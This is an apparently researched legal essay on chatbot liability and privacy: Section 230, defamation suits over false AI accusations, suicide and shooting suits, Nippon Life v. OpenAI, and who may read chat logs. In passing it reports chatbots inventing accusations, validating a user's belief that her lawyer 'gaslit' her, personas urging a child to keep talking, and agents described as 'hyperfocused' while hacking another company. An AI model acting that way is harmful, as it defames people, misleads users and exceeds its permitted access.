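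The author picture fits most chatbot answers better, because the model generates the sentence even when many web pages contributed to it. But Gorsuch's list of protected activities includes digesting, and a chatbot that searches the web and summarises three articles is arguably digesting them. If one article libels the builder and the summary repeats it accurately, the accusation came from the article, but if the summary confuses him with another man, the accusation is new. A court might therefore have to accept the search engine comparison for one sentence of an answer and reject it for the next. Lawfare makes a similar distinction for Grok, a chatbot that answers questions on the social network X. X can argue that a user's post about a war video is somebody else's content, but when the user asks Grok whether the video is real, the platform supplies the answer itself.

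Richard Seeborg, a federal judge in California, applied the distinction in March 2026. In *Bouck v. Meta*, investors sued the owner of Facebook after losing money in a pump-and-dump scheme, in which fraudsters talk up a cheap share and then sell their own holdings. The investors alleged that the fraudsters had written their advertisements with Advantage+ Creative, a Meta tool that generates new promotional text and images from an advertiser's message. *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog, quotes Seeborg's reasoning that although the fraudsters supplied the inspiration, "that language is still the creation of Meta". He refused to dismiss the case under Section 230. The same day, he dismissed *Suddeth v. Meta*, a suit over the same kind of fraud, because those plaintiffs complained only that Meta's algorithms had spread advertisements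 the fraudsters had written themselves.

The two rulings are unusually good evidence that a comparison can be decisive, because the judge, the defendant and the type of fraud were the same, and the main difference was who had allegedly written the words. Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, lawyers at Katten, called the *Bouck* ruling unprecedented. No court in the Ninth Circuit had previously allowed a claim to proceed on the theory that a platform had created unlawful advertisements that someone else made with its AI tool.

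The investors still lost. In June Seeborg held that if Meta's own false statements had led people to buy shares, their claim was really a securities claim, and a federal statute bars bringing such claims under state law. Meta had lost its immunity because it was treated as an author, and it then won the case for the same reason. Another judge followed him in two similar suits in July. Nobody had to prove what the tool had written, because all of these rulings were on motions to dismiss, which test whether the plaintiff's allegations would support a claim if they were true.

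AI companies have often not raised Section 230. An interviewee told Fortune (2025) that Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play characters, had not invoked the statute in a suit over a teenager's death, and took this as a sign that it was probably not a valid defence. Quinn Emanuel's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) offers another explanation, that plaintiffs now avoid the statute by basing their claims on how companies design chatbots. Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026) says courts are increasingly reluctant to apply the protection at the dismissal stage. A harder test may come from a suit in which three Tennessee teenagers allege that Grok turned photographs of them into sexual images (Miller, *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits*, 2026), because a user supplies the photograph and the request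 but the software makes the picture.

### The airline's chatbot

Canada has no Section 230, and its best-known chatbot case was a small claim about an air fare. In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that a customer could apply for the reduced fare after travelling. DWW's *BC Tribunal Finds Air Canada Liable for Inaccurate Advice* notes that this answer linked to another page of the site that contradicted it. Moffatt paid the ordinary fare, applied for the reduction, and learned from Air Canada's staff that the airline did not allow applications after travel.

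Christopher Rivers of British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal decided the claim in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Rivers, 2024). He recorded that the airline said it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot, but did not explain why. Rivers wrote that "in effect" this made the chatbot a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which he called "a remarkable submission". Those words are his account of where Air Canada's argument led, though people often attribute the theory to the airline.

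He answered that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site, whether on a static page or in a chat. He found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that customers did not have to check one part of the website against another. Mondaq's *It Was My Chatbot Not Me* gives the total award, including interest and fees, as $812.02.

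Rivers compared the chatbot to a web page only in passing. If he had compared it to a person at a ticket counter, Air Canada would still have lost, because a business generally answers for what its staff tell customers in the course of their work. The airline would have escaped liability only if the chatbot could itself be a defendant, which the law does not allow. An American case about software, *Mobley v. Workday*, has since involved agency law, but the alleged agent is the software company, not the software.

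The ruling also doesn't depend on how language models work. Air Canada had given Rivers no information about the nature of its chatbot, and Moffatt used it the month OpenAI released ChatGPT, so it may well have run on scripted replies. The ruling is easy to apply to newer systems because a company that invites customers to rely on its website takes the risk of mistakes, whatever produces the text. It is less useful against the provider of a general chatbot, whose product answers questions about other companies' fares and who has no contract with the airline's customers to perform.

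### Walters and the reader who knew better

In May 2023, Frederick Riehl, who edited a website about guns, used ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit brought by a gun-rights group. He pasted in parts of the complaint and got accurate summaries. When he then supplied a link, ChatGPT at first replied that it could not open the link, but later generated a description of a different complaint, in which the group accused a radio host named Mark Walters of embezzling its money. Walters had no part in the lawsuit. Riehl found out within a couple of hours that the accusation was false and never published it, but Walters sued OpenAI for defamation.

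In May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason, of a Georgia trial court, granted OpenAI summary judgment, which is a ruling without trial after both sides have gathered evidence. According to Quinn Emanuel, she found that because of ChatGPT's disclaimers and warnings, no reasonable person could have taken the output as a statement of actual facts. That finding was easier to accept because Riehl knew that ChatGPT made mistakes, had just received a reply that it could not read the document, had the means to check the output, and did not believe it.

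Cason also found that OpenAI's extensive work to reduce false output showed it had not been negligent, and that there was no evidence of "actual malice". Public figures must prove actual malice to win a defamation case in the US, which means showing that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Walters also had no damages to recover. He would therefore have lost even without the disclaimers, though other companies quote the part of the ruling about them.

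Google did so in Delaware, where Robby Starbuck, a filmmaker and activist, sued over 22 statements its AI products generated between August and October 2025. They included claims that he had been accused of raping a minor, had taken part in the riot at the US Capitol, and had shot a man in the leg. Google did not contend that any of the statements were true. In July 2026 the judge refused to dismiss *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026). She distinguished *Walters* because Cason had evidence of which warnings Riehl saw, whereas nobody had yet shown which warnings Google's users saw. Delaware also does not require proof that a reader believed the statement, though Georgia does on Google's account of *Walters*.

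Starbuck also alleged, as Walters could not, that he had warned the company. He had complained publicly in 2023 about false statements from Google's earlier chatbot, Bard, and had written to Google's legal department twice in the weeks before the 22 statements. Adams held that these letters could support actual malice if they reached the people responsible and those people did nothing. Defamation law requires the plaintiff to bring knowledge "home" to particular people in an organisation, so having the right information somewhere in a model's training text would not be enough.

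Adams was less careful with what the software had generated about itself. Starbuck alleged that Google's AI had admitted giving false statements about him to 2,843,917 users and having a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people like him. Google replied that he was asking the court to believe the AI only when it suited him. Adams answered that on a motion to dismiss she had to ask only what was possible, and wrote that it was possible the AI tracked its users and could "review and understand its own programming and design".

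Adams made the same mistake as the lawyer in *Mata* and the judge in *Weber*, though it was more excusable here, since Delaware's pleading rules are very generous and Adams left for later the question of whether the figure was true. But a model normally has no record of its conversations with other users, and it can generate an exact figure without one. Adams called the figure the "necessary link" between the 22 statements and anyone who might have read them. Without it, Starbuck would have had to rely on his vaguer allegations about his children and colleagues, and on two unnamed people who had asked him about some of the claims.

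### If chatbots are usually right

The *Walters* argument about disclaimers will probably get weaker as models improve. When invented facts were common, a careful reader had reason to doubt every name and date. A reader who has checked a hundred answers and found them right can reasonably believe the next one, and the companies encourage this by selling their products for research. A warning that a chatbot can make mistakes doesn't identify the mistaken sentence, and a newspaper could not escape a libel claim by printing on every page that some of its stories might be false.

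However, defamation also requires fault, which is harder to prove when a company's model is better. A company whose model rarely invents accusations has a good argument that it took reasonable care. Actual malice is also harder to prove, because nobody at the company can know in advance which rare answer will be false. So as errors decline, readers have more reason to believe a false statement, and its victim has less chance of proving fault.

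The most promising complaints are therefore those like Starbuck's, in which the company learns of a particular falsehood and its model keeps generating it. Even then, a developer cannot find and delete one sentence from a model the way a newspaper can retract an article. It can block answers about a named person, correct the sources the model retrieves, or retrain the model, but none of these is certain to stop every version of the claim. Google argued that Starbuck should have said what the company could have done. Adams found no authority requiring that in a complaint, but a jury would probably want to know.

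### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer was 14 when he killed himself in Florida in February 2024. He had spent months talking to chatbots on Character.AI and become attached to one that played a character from *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google. The defendants argued that the First Amendment barred her claims because courts had rejected similar suits over songs, films and games.

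In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway declined to dismiss most of the case. She accepted that the company could invoke its users' right to receive speech, but was not prepared to hold, at that stage, that the chatbot's output was speech. The defendants had listed media that the app resembled without explaining why a language model's words count as expression. Conway wanted to know how the app resembled a game or a film, not just that it did, and few judges in these cases have examined a comparison that closely.

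She did not hold that the output lacks protection, and there are serious arguments on both sides. People have an interest in reading words whoever or whatever produced them, and a government free to censor chatbots would control much of what its citizens read. The developers also make choices about what their models will and won't generate. But nobody at Character.AI wrote or chose the particular sentences Setzer read, and freedom of speech has usually protected what some person meant to express.

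The argument also creates a problem for the companies, because the more firmly a company claims a chatbot's words as its own speech under the First Amendment, the harder it is to describe them as somebody else's under Section 230. A company could reconcile the two positions by saying the speech is the user's, but that is difficult when the user is a child and the complaint is about the chatbot's replies.

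Conway also had to decide whether the app was a product, because the maker of a defective product can be liable without proof of negligence. American courts have generally refused to treat ideas as products. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), the Ninth Circuit rejected a product liability claim by two people who had relied on a mushroom encyclopedia, eaten poisonous mushrooms and needed liver transplants. Conway held that Character.AI was a product for Garcia's claims about defects in the app, such as its failure to confirm users' ages, but not for her claims about ideas or expressions in the conversations.

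That division works well for a missing age check. It is harder to apply to a character that claims to be human and urges a child to keep talking, because the company may have designed that behaviour, but it consists entirely of words. According to Quinn Emanuel, Conway found it plausible that the defendants owed a duty of care because the risks of humanlike systems were foreseeable. A jury might have had to decide which of the harmful sentences came from the design.

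In January 2026 the parties told the court they had agreed to settle. No jury decided whether the app was defective or had caused Setzer's death, and no appeals court reviewed Conway's treatment of speech or products. Later plaintiffs can cite her order, but it remains one trial judge's ruling on allegations.

### A reader learning to write

In June 2025, two federal judges in San Francisco disagreed about whether training a language model is like teaching a person to write. Authors had sued Anthropic and Meta for copying books to train their models, and both companies pleaded fair use, which allows some copying without permission. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, William Alsup likened the model to a reader who learns to write, and thought the authors might as well object that teaching schoolchildren to write produces competing books. Two days later, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, Vince Chhabria rejected the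 comparison because no schoolchild can produce countless competing works in a tiny fraction of the time. He still ruled for Meta because the authors had offered too little evidence of harm to their market, so both companies won on training. With better evidence, the disagreement could lead to opposite results, because Alsup used the comparison to dismiss a harm that Chhabria thought would often defeat fair use. The Regulatory Review's *Why Metaphors Matter in AI Law and Policy* describes an earlier dispute over image generators, which one side called "collage tools" and the other "art inspectors".

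### What a provider knew

Families have brought many claims like Garcia's against OpenAI. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself in April 2025, sued in California that August. Law360's *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide* reports a later California suit by a Canadian mother over her daughter's death. In October 2026 Tech Justice Law (2026), an organisation that represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits, one over the death of a 15-year-old.

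Suits over shootings raise the further question of whether a company is liable to victims who never used its chatbot. A widow whose husband died in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan it. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss a suit over the attack, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman intended and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The widow replies that the First Amendment does not protect the company's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

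Picturing a chatbot as a notebook or as a therapist leads to very different conclusions about liability. Nobody would sue the maker of a notebook in which a gunman wrote his plans, but since a 1976 decision of California's Supreme Court, therapists there can be liable for failing to protect someone a patient has threatened. Like a therapist, ChatGPT replies, but it has no professional relationship with the user and cannot recognise a duty. Unlike the notebook maker, OpenAI receives what the user writes. Its duty should therefore depend less on which picture a judge prefers than on what its systems detected, what its staff saw, and what they could have done in time.

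But a company's software might flag a conversation that no employee reads. In *Bouck*, Meta said that an automated system had reviewed the fraudulent advertisements, so no human had looked at them even briefly. Seeborg was not persuaded, since Meta had chosen to use the software and could not then plead ignorance. Eric Goldman's blog criticises him for passing too quickly over the question of when a machine "knows" something. The criticism is fair, though Seeborg may not have needed an answer. A court can hold that a company should have known what its screening was meant to find, even if the software itself cannot know anything. That would support a negligence claim, but not a claim that requires actual knowledge.

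### Nippon Life v. OpenAI

In an Illinois case, the insurer Nippon Life wants to hold OpenAI responsible for the conduct of Nippon's opponent in court. Graciela Dela Torre had settled a disability claim against Nippon in January 2024. A year later she wanted to reopen it, but her lawyer told her that the release she had signed prevented it. Kalish (2026), in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, recounts what Nippon alleges happened next. Dela Torre uploaded the correspondence to ChatGPT and asked whether her lawyer had "gaslit" her. ChatGPT said he had. She dismissed her lawyers and used ChatGPT to write more than sixty filings in two lawsuits. At least one filing contained an invented citation.

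Nippon sued OpenAI in March 2026 for interfering with the settlement, helping Dela Torre abuse the legal process, and practising law without a licence. Nippon wants $300,000 in compensation, $10 million in punitive damages, and an order to stop OpenAI practising law in Illinois, according to Brown's *Chatbots Open a Legal Can of Worms Over Liability, Ethics and Procedure* (2026). *Are AI Tools Practicing Law?* (National Law Review, 2026) quotes Nippon's argument that a court may infer intent when a developer knows of users' violations and materially contributes to them.

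OpenAI replied that ChatGPT is "not a 'person,' but a tool" that predicts the most appropriate sequence of words, and so cannot practise law or knowingly induce anyone to break a contract. It also said that ChatGPT improves access to justice. These statements are compatible, though Kalish accuses the company of inconsistency, because a legal textbook is also useful and has no intentions. OpenAI's reply is weak because Nippon is suing the company, whose employees do have knowledge and intentions. Nippon made this point in its own reply. It added that a manufacturer is responsible for its tools, and alleged that OpenAI knew of Dela Torre's chats because it monitors conversations.

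Kalish thinks the licensing claim would be clear-cut if an unlicensed friend had given Dela Torre the same help. Courts have been less strict about publications. New York's highest court held in 1967 that a man who sold a guide to avoiding probate was not practising law, because he did not advise any particular reader. But in 1999 a federal court in Texas held that a program called Quicken Family Lawyer amounted to unlicensed practice, partly because it tailored documents to the user's answers. The Texas legislature changed the law within months. ChatGPT's alleged advice to Dela Torre was far more personal than either product's, so the book is a poor comparison, even if the friend is an imperfect one.

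The two sides have also argued over whether an AI system can intend anything. Nippon cited legal scholars at Stanford who found that AI agents persist, adapt and strategise, behaviour that courts traditionally treat as a sign of intent. OpenAI answered that persistence is not enough and that the AI must have desired the outcome. Nippon then produced an OpenAI report that described the company's agents as "hyperfocused" on a goal when they hacked into another company. This is awkward for OpenAI but proves little about Dela Torre's chats. Engineers use such words to describe what a system does, and an agent's behaviour during a hack is poor evidence of what a chatbot wanted when it helped to draft a motion.

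The same kind of claim has appeared in medicine. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes a suit by parents who say that ChatGPT effectively practised medicine without a licence by giving their daughter a schedule for reducing her anti-seizure drugs.

Nippon's case was still pending in October 2026, and its choice of statute may limit what the court decides. Illinois has a nineteenth-century law that bars unlicensed persons from practising law and a 1917 law that forbids corporations to provide legal services. As Kalish points out, the 1917 law is the obvious one to use against a company, but Nippon relied on the older one. If the judge dismisses the licensing claim on the ground that ChatGPT is a tool and a tool cannot practise law, that ruling will not determine whether OpenAI can break the 1917 law by selling a tool that does a lawyer's work.

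## 2025 and 2026: who may read the chat logs

Whether OpenAI is liable for a user's crime may depend on what the user typed, and the company often still has the conversation. Newspapers suing OpenAI want chat logs to see how people use ChatGPT, police want suspects' chats, and plaintiffs in a shooting case want to quote the killer's chats in public. Judges have applied older law about banks, telephones and email to these requests. The outcome depends largely on whether they think a person typing into a chatbot is telling a company something or using a machine that the company runs.

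### Banks, post offices and phones

Under *Katz v. United States* (1967), police conduct a Fourth Amendment "search", and generally need a warrant, when they intrude on an expectation of privacy that society accepts as reasonable. Under the third-party doctrine, people can lose that expectation by handing information to somebody else. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Supreme Court held that a bank customer had no constitutional right to privacy in his cheques and deposit slips, because he had taken the risk that the bank would pass them on. The Court applied the same reasoning to the phone numbers a person dials in *Smith v. Maryland* (1979).

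Email passes through a company's computers too, so a strict version of the doctrine would leave it unprotected. The Sixth Circuit rejected that result in *United States v. Warshak* (2010), after investigators had obtained about 27,000 emails from a supplement seller's provider without a warrant. The court compared the provider to a post office because it carries messages to other people, unlike a bank, which receives cheques for its own use. The emails were protected even though the provider's contract allowed staff some access, but the court suggested that the result might be different if a provider announced it would "audit, inspect, and monitor" customers' emails.

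The Supreme Court limited the doctrine in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). Police had obtained at least a week of records showing which cell towers a robbery suspect's phone had connected to. The Court held that this was a search, because the records revealed far more than bank slips do and people who carry phones don't really choose to share them.

The U.S. Supreme Court went further in June 2026, in *Chatrie v. United States*. Police investigating a robbery at a Virginia credit union had required Google to identify phones that had been nearby, using data from Location History, a feature users must switch on. The government argued that switching it on was a voluntary choice. Justice Elena Kagan answered that nearly everything people do on a smartphone requires some such choice, and that they do not share information "in the normal sense of wanting a third party to see or use it". She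 compared the location records to emails, documents, photographs and calendars, which a user "reasonably views as his own" even when Google stores them. Justice Gorsuch, who agreed only with the result, asked whether the majority meant to give the third-party doctrine "a quiet burial".

Chatbot conversations fall awkwardly between these cases. Under *Warshak*'s reasoning, a provider that carries messages between people is like a post office, but a chatbot user exchanges messages only with the provider's own software, which makes OpenAI look more like the bank. Under Kagan's reasoning, the question is whether the user wants the company to see or use the text. The user does want the software to use it, and a judge who pictures the chatbot as an interlocutor could say that this is sharing in the ordinary sense. A judge who pictures it as a tool could treat the chat like a letter drafted in an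 online word processor. The second view is more convincing, because the letter also goes through a company's software and Kagan listed documents among the things that stay private.

The search engine comparison could lead to the opposite result. According to Fallon, a lawyer at Robinson+Cole, Pennsylvania's highest court held in *Commonwealth v. Kurtz* (2025) that people generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in unprotected Google searches. *Chatrie*, decided later, did not settle the point. *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud* (2026), an analysis by the law firm WilmerHale, notes that Justice Samuel Alito warned in dissent that the majority's logic might reach search histories, which he thought the third-party doctrine plainly covered. If a chat counts as a long search query, police may be able to argue that the Constitution does not protect it. They probably can't if it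 counts as a private document.

AI agents may complicate the argument. Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain*, a law firm's report of a panel discussion, raises the possibility of a user losing a reasonable expectation of privacy by relying on several layers of agents and plug-ins, because so many companies may have access to the data. Under *Chatrie*, the number of companies should matter less than whether the user meant any of them to read the data.

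### Twenty million conversations

The Fourth Amendment restrains the government, so it does not apply when one private party demands documents from another. In civil discovery, a judge asks whether the material is relevant and whether producing it would be disproportionate. The privacy of people outside the lawsuit is one consideration among several.

The largest dispute of this kind is the copyright litigation in New York, in which the *New York Times* and others allege that OpenAI trained ChatGPT on their work without permission. They wanted users' conversations as evidence of what ChatGPT generates. In May 2025 Ona Wang, the magistrate judge handling discovery, ordered OpenAI to preserve output it would otherwise have deleted, including chats users had chosen to delete. VentureBeat's *Sam Altman calls for AI privilege as OpenAI clarifies court order* reports that the order exempted ChatGPT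 Enterprise and certain business customers whose data OpenAI does not retain. Wang indicated the order was temporary and told the parties to plan a test of whether deleted chats differed materially from the rest.

OpenAI asked the district judge, Sidney Stein, to overrule her, and he refused in June. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), he thought it a "permissible inference" that some users would want to delete chats because they had infringed copyright. That's possible, but people also delete chats about their health, marriages and jobs, and nobody had yet compared the two sets. The inference is strong enough to justify keeping the evidence until somebody can examine it, but it would be a poor reason to hand over the deleted chats.

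The parties then argued about how many conversations OpenAI had to produce. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that the plaintiffs asked in July for a sample of 120 million, and that OpenAI offered 20 million with identifying details removed. OpenAI later proposed to search that sample and hand over only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' works. On November 7 Wang ordered it to produce all 20 million. According to the National Law Review, she reasoned that even conversations containing nothing from the plaintiffs' articles could be relevant to OpenAI's fair use defence. For example, if most people use ChatGPT for recipes and computer code, that may help OpenAI show that people don't use it in place of a newspaper.

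Wang relied on three safeguards for users. The sample was a tiny part of the tens of billions of logs OpenAI held, the company would de-identify it, and a protective order limited what the lawyers could do with it. The small sample reduces the number of people affected but doesn't protect those whose chats are in it. De-identification is hard to do well, because people identify themselves by what they write about. In 2006 the internet company AOL published some 20 million searches with users' names replaced by numbers, and reporters from the *New York Times* itself soon traced one user, a widow in Georgia, from her queries. A chat usually contains more personal detail than a search. The protective order is therefore the most important safeguard, because it let only the lawyers and experts in the case see the logs, while AOL had put its data on the open internet. But that group can grow. In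 a December memorandum, OpenAI (2025) objected that Wang had also ordered it to give the same logs to the plaintiffs in a related class action.

### "Voluntarily submitted"

Stein upheld Wang's orders in January 2026. OpenAI had relied on *SEC v. Rajaratnam* (2010), in which the federal appeals court for New York set aside an order to produce wiretapped phone calls in a securities case. The trial judge had issued that order before anyone had ruled on whether the wiretaps were lawful, and had not limited it to relevant calls. The lack of a relevance limit helped OpenAI's argument, since OpenAI was also objecting to producing irrelevant conversations. Stein distinguished the case, writing in a passage quoted by the law firm Jones Walker that ChatGPT's users, unlike people whose phones the government had tapped, "voluntarily submitted their communications" to OpenAI.

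This answers part of OpenAI's argument well. People who are secretly recorded have not agreed to the recording, and if the wiretap was illegal, every further disclosure adds to the wrong. OpenAI obtained its logs lawfully from people who knew they were typing into its product. But whether people shared something voluntarily has little bearing on how private it is. Patients tell their doctors things voluntarily, and the senders of Warshak's emails voluntarily submitted them to a provider. The distinction also does not explain why a court should be less careful about relevance when the conversations are voluntary.

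Jones Walker calls the distinction fatal to OpenAI's privacy objection, which probably overstates its importance. Stein found that Wang had "adequately balanced" users' privacy interest against the relevance of the logs, given the safeguards, and he could overturn her only if her rulings were clearly erroneous or contrary to law. Because that standard is so deferential, and *Rajaratnam* itself allows wiretap recordings in civil discovery under the right conditions, he might well have upheld the order without the comparison.

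Other judges have nevertheless used the remark and the older cases in the 2026 disputes over a different question, whether chats are privileged. The judge in *Heppner* relied on Stein's decision, and the judge in *Morgan* drew on *Warshak* and *Carpenter*.

### A tape recorder or a second listener

California's courts have been asking a similar question about companies that process other people's conversations. The state's Invasion of Privacy Act, passed in 1967, forbids anyone to secretly listen to or read a communication in transit without everyone's consent, and allows victims to claim $5,000 per violation. A participant in a conversation cannot eavesdrop on it. Suppose a customer phones a shop, and the shop uses another company's software to transcribe the call. If the software is the shop's tool, like a tape recorder on the desk, the customer and the shop are the only participants, and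 nobody has violated this part of the statute. If the software company counts as a separate listener, it has eavesdropped on the call.

The diet company Noom used software from FullStory to record what visitors typed and clicked on its website. In *Graham v. Noom* (2021), a federal judge in San Francisco likened the software to a tape recorder. The judge held that FullStory was an extension of Noom, because it supplied a tool for analysing Noom's own data and the plaintiffs did not allege that FullStory used the data for itself.

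Two years later, in *Javier v. Assurance IQ*, another judge of the same court disagreed. He asked whether the vendor was capable of using the data for its own purposes, regardless of whether it had done so. The statute has a separate clause about using intercepted information, so requiring proof of use under the listening clause would make one of them redundant.

Judge Rita Lin applied this capability test to AI in *Ambriz v. Google* (February 2025). The plaintiffs had phoned the customer service lines of companies such as Verizon and Hulu, which used a Google product for call centres. Google's software could answer the call as a virtual agent, or transcribe the caller's conversation with a human employee and suggest replies during the call. Google argued that it was only supplying a tool, and its terms said it would not train models on the callers' data without its business customer's permission.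 Lin refused to dismiss the case, reasoning that if Google could use the data once its customer agreed, it was capable of using it. In August 2025 another judge of the same court allowed similar claims to proceed against ConverseNow, whose AI assistant takes restaurants' phone orders.

The capability test has the merit of depending on facts about the service, not on whether the software has a voice or a name. It would treat a recorder that keeps everything in the shop differently from a service that sends the call to a company that builds AI models. Its weakness is that almost all online services have the capability, since any firm that stores readable data on its own computers could in principle analyse it. Courts ought therefore to give some weight to technical barriers and to contracts that forbid such analysis outright. A test of actual use would be fairer to vendors who keep their promises,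 but callers can rarely find out before suing what a vendor does with their data. All four rulings came from trial judges at the dismissal stage, so none found that a vendor had broken the law.

When somebody uses ChatGPT directly, OpenAI is the company at the other end, so it is hard to describe it as a third party listening in. Knowing Machines' *A.T. v. OpenAI* describes a suit in which users complained about what they typed both into ChatGPT and into other companies' websites that had ChatGPT built in. The complaint about other websites is much closer to *Ambriz*, because a visitor to a travel site may not know that OpenAI receives the text.

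OpenAI's other defence is consent. MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the company argued that its terms "expressly inform users" that it may disclose their prompts to third parties. Anyone who wants to argue that chats are not confidential can now quote that statement. It seems inconsistent with OpenAI's concern for users' privacy in New York, but the two positions can be reconciled, since a person may accept that a company shares data with its suppliers without accepting that a newspaper's lawyers will read it.

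### Does the Stored Communications Act cover ChatGPT?

On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025, but the shooter had opened another. Survivors, families and the provincial government sued OpenAI in California for negligence, and the company asked the court to keep the chat logs sealed.

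Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused on December 3 to keep the logs secret. According to CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026), a Canadian Press report, she found that OpenAI had not given specific, compelling reasons that outweighed the public's interest in access. The press had already reported much of the material. OpenAI had cited British Columbia's privacy law and a continuing police investigation, but the police had not asked for secrecy and the province opposed it. The judge ordered the logs released on December 8, except for passages such as practical advice on making weapons, which the plaintiffs had also wanted to withhold.

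OpenAI also relied on the Stored Communications Act, a 1986 federal law that restricts when a provider may disclose the contents of customers' electronic communications. Corley found, in the Canadian Press's paraphrase, that the company had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT. Faisal (2026), in *Judge Orders OpenAI to Release Tumbler Ridge Shooter's ChatGPT Logs*, adds that OpenAI had not shown that the Act covered the shooter's second account either.

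Congress wrote the Act when email was new, and had in mind a sender, a recipient and a company between them. A prompt has a sender, but it is not obvious who receives it. Pfefferkorn (2026), in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, argues that this does not matter. For more than twenty years courts have treated the data that passes between a person's browser and a website as electronic communications, though only a computer is at the other end, and search queries as the contents of those communications. Pfefferkorn also cites the surveillance specialists Rick Salgado and Stephanie Pell, who conclude from the Act's history that a communication does not need a second person. On this view, both the prompt and the reply are protected.

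That is persuasive about what a chat is, but the Act restricts only two kinds of company, so it applies only if OpenAI is one of them. One kind, an "electronic communication service", lets its users send and receive communications. Courts held in the early 2000s that communicating with customers through a website did not make Amazon or the airline JetBlue such a service, and a judge could say the same of OpenAI. The Act also allows disclosure if the "addressee or intended recipient" consents. If OpenAI is the recipient of a prompt, it could apparently give that consent itself, which would leave the user with very little protection.

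The other category, a "remote computing service", offers the public computer storage or processing, which fairly describes ChatGPT. Comparing the chatbot to a tool helps the user here, because the Act protects material that a customer sends to be processed. But the protection applies only if the provider is not authorised to look at the contents for purposes other than storage and processing. Coverage could therefore depend on a setting that most users have never looked at. A consumer account whose terms let the company train models on conversations might fall outside the Act, while a business account that forbids training stays inside it.

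Lawyers have tended to think the Act covers chatbots. The panel Perkins Coie reported on agreed that many chatbots probably fit both categories, though Colorado Lawyer's *From Prompt to Production* says only time will tell. Corley's ruling does not settle the question, because she found only that the company had failed to prove coverage, and a better-argued motion might succeed. Her case was also very unlike most disputes about the Act. She was deciding whether to seal documents, the provider was itself the defendant, the user was dead, and no individual had come forward to claim privacy.

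A divorce is a more typical example. Colorado Lawyer explains that the Act bars providers from handing over the contents of communications in response to a civil subpoena, but does not excuse the parties from producing what they control. If the Act covers ChatGPT, a wife who wants her husband's chats has to demand them from him. If it doesn't, she could subpoena OpenAI, and the husband would have to object quickly or rely on the company to protect him. The Act also wouldn't stop OpenAI in that case from voluntarily giving a customer's conversations to anyone, though the company's privacy policy and other laws might.

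In New York and California, OpenAI argued for the privacy of users who were not in court, and it had its own reasons for keeping the logs from its opponents. A judge can fairly discount its arguments for that reason, but the users' interests are no weaker because a self-interested company is the only one defending them.

### Chats as evidence of crime

Prosecutors have so far mostly avoided these questions by getting a warrant. Legal Tech Monitor's *Surprise, Surprise* (2026) warned lawyers and their clients in July that the government can use the Stored Communications Act to force an AI company to produce a person's conversations. Pfefferkorn describes a warrant citing the Act's provisions on stored contents, which federal agents in Maine served on OpenAI in 2025. She takes the citation as a sign that the government accepts that the Act applies, but concedes the agent may have copied the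 wording from an earlier application for emails. The FBI has also used a warrant to get a suspect's prompts to Grok from its maker, xAI.

Company policy also matters while the law is unsettled. OpenAI's policy requires a warrant or its equivalent before it gives American police the content of chats. xAI's requires "appropriate legal process such as a subpoena, court order, or warrant", which could be a much lower standard, since prosecutors can often issue a subpoena without persuading a judge that they are likely to find evidence. If courts decide that the Act does not cover chatbots, users will depend on these policies and on how far judges extend *Chatrie*. WilmerHale thinks the decision suggests that the Constitution independently requires a warrant for material people keep in the cloud.

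Police often don't need to get chat logs from the company, because the conversations are on a phone or laptop they already have. The user's half of a chat is easy to use in court, like a party's other statements, but it can be hard to tell what it proves. In October 2025 federal prosecutors charged a man with setting a fire that later grew into the Palisades Fire in Los Angeles. The criminal complaint cited a picture of people fleeing a burning forest, which he had asked ChatGPT to generate months before the fire. It also cited a question he had typed on the night of the fire, about whether someone is at fault if a cigarette starts a fire. He pleaded not guilty. The picture is weak evidence, because people ask for pictures of all sorts of disasters. The question could have come from a guilty man, from a careless smoker, or, as investigators suggested, from someone trying to create an innocent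 explanation.

Jurors may read such messages as confessions because they look like one side of a conversation. People do confide in chatbots, often explaining far more of their circumstances than they would to a search engine. But they also write fiction, test the software and ask about things they don't intend to do. A prosecutor who offers three lines of a chat should expect the defence to offer the rest, and a judge should usually let the jury see it.

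The warrant in Maine was also unusual because the agents started with prompts a suspect had used, rather than a named account, and asked OpenAI whose they were. Pfefferkorn points out that a company able to find one account this way could presumably list everyone who had typed a particular thing, though a demand for such a list would conflict with OpenAI's rule that requests must identify the accounts. She fears that these "reverse" warrants will spread as warrants for location data did. Google received 982 location warrants in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020, according to *Chatrie*. In July 2025 it moved Location History onto users' own devices, and it says it can no longer answer such warrants. A chatbot company would have more trouble doing the same, because its computers have to read a message to reply to it, but it could keep conversations for less time.

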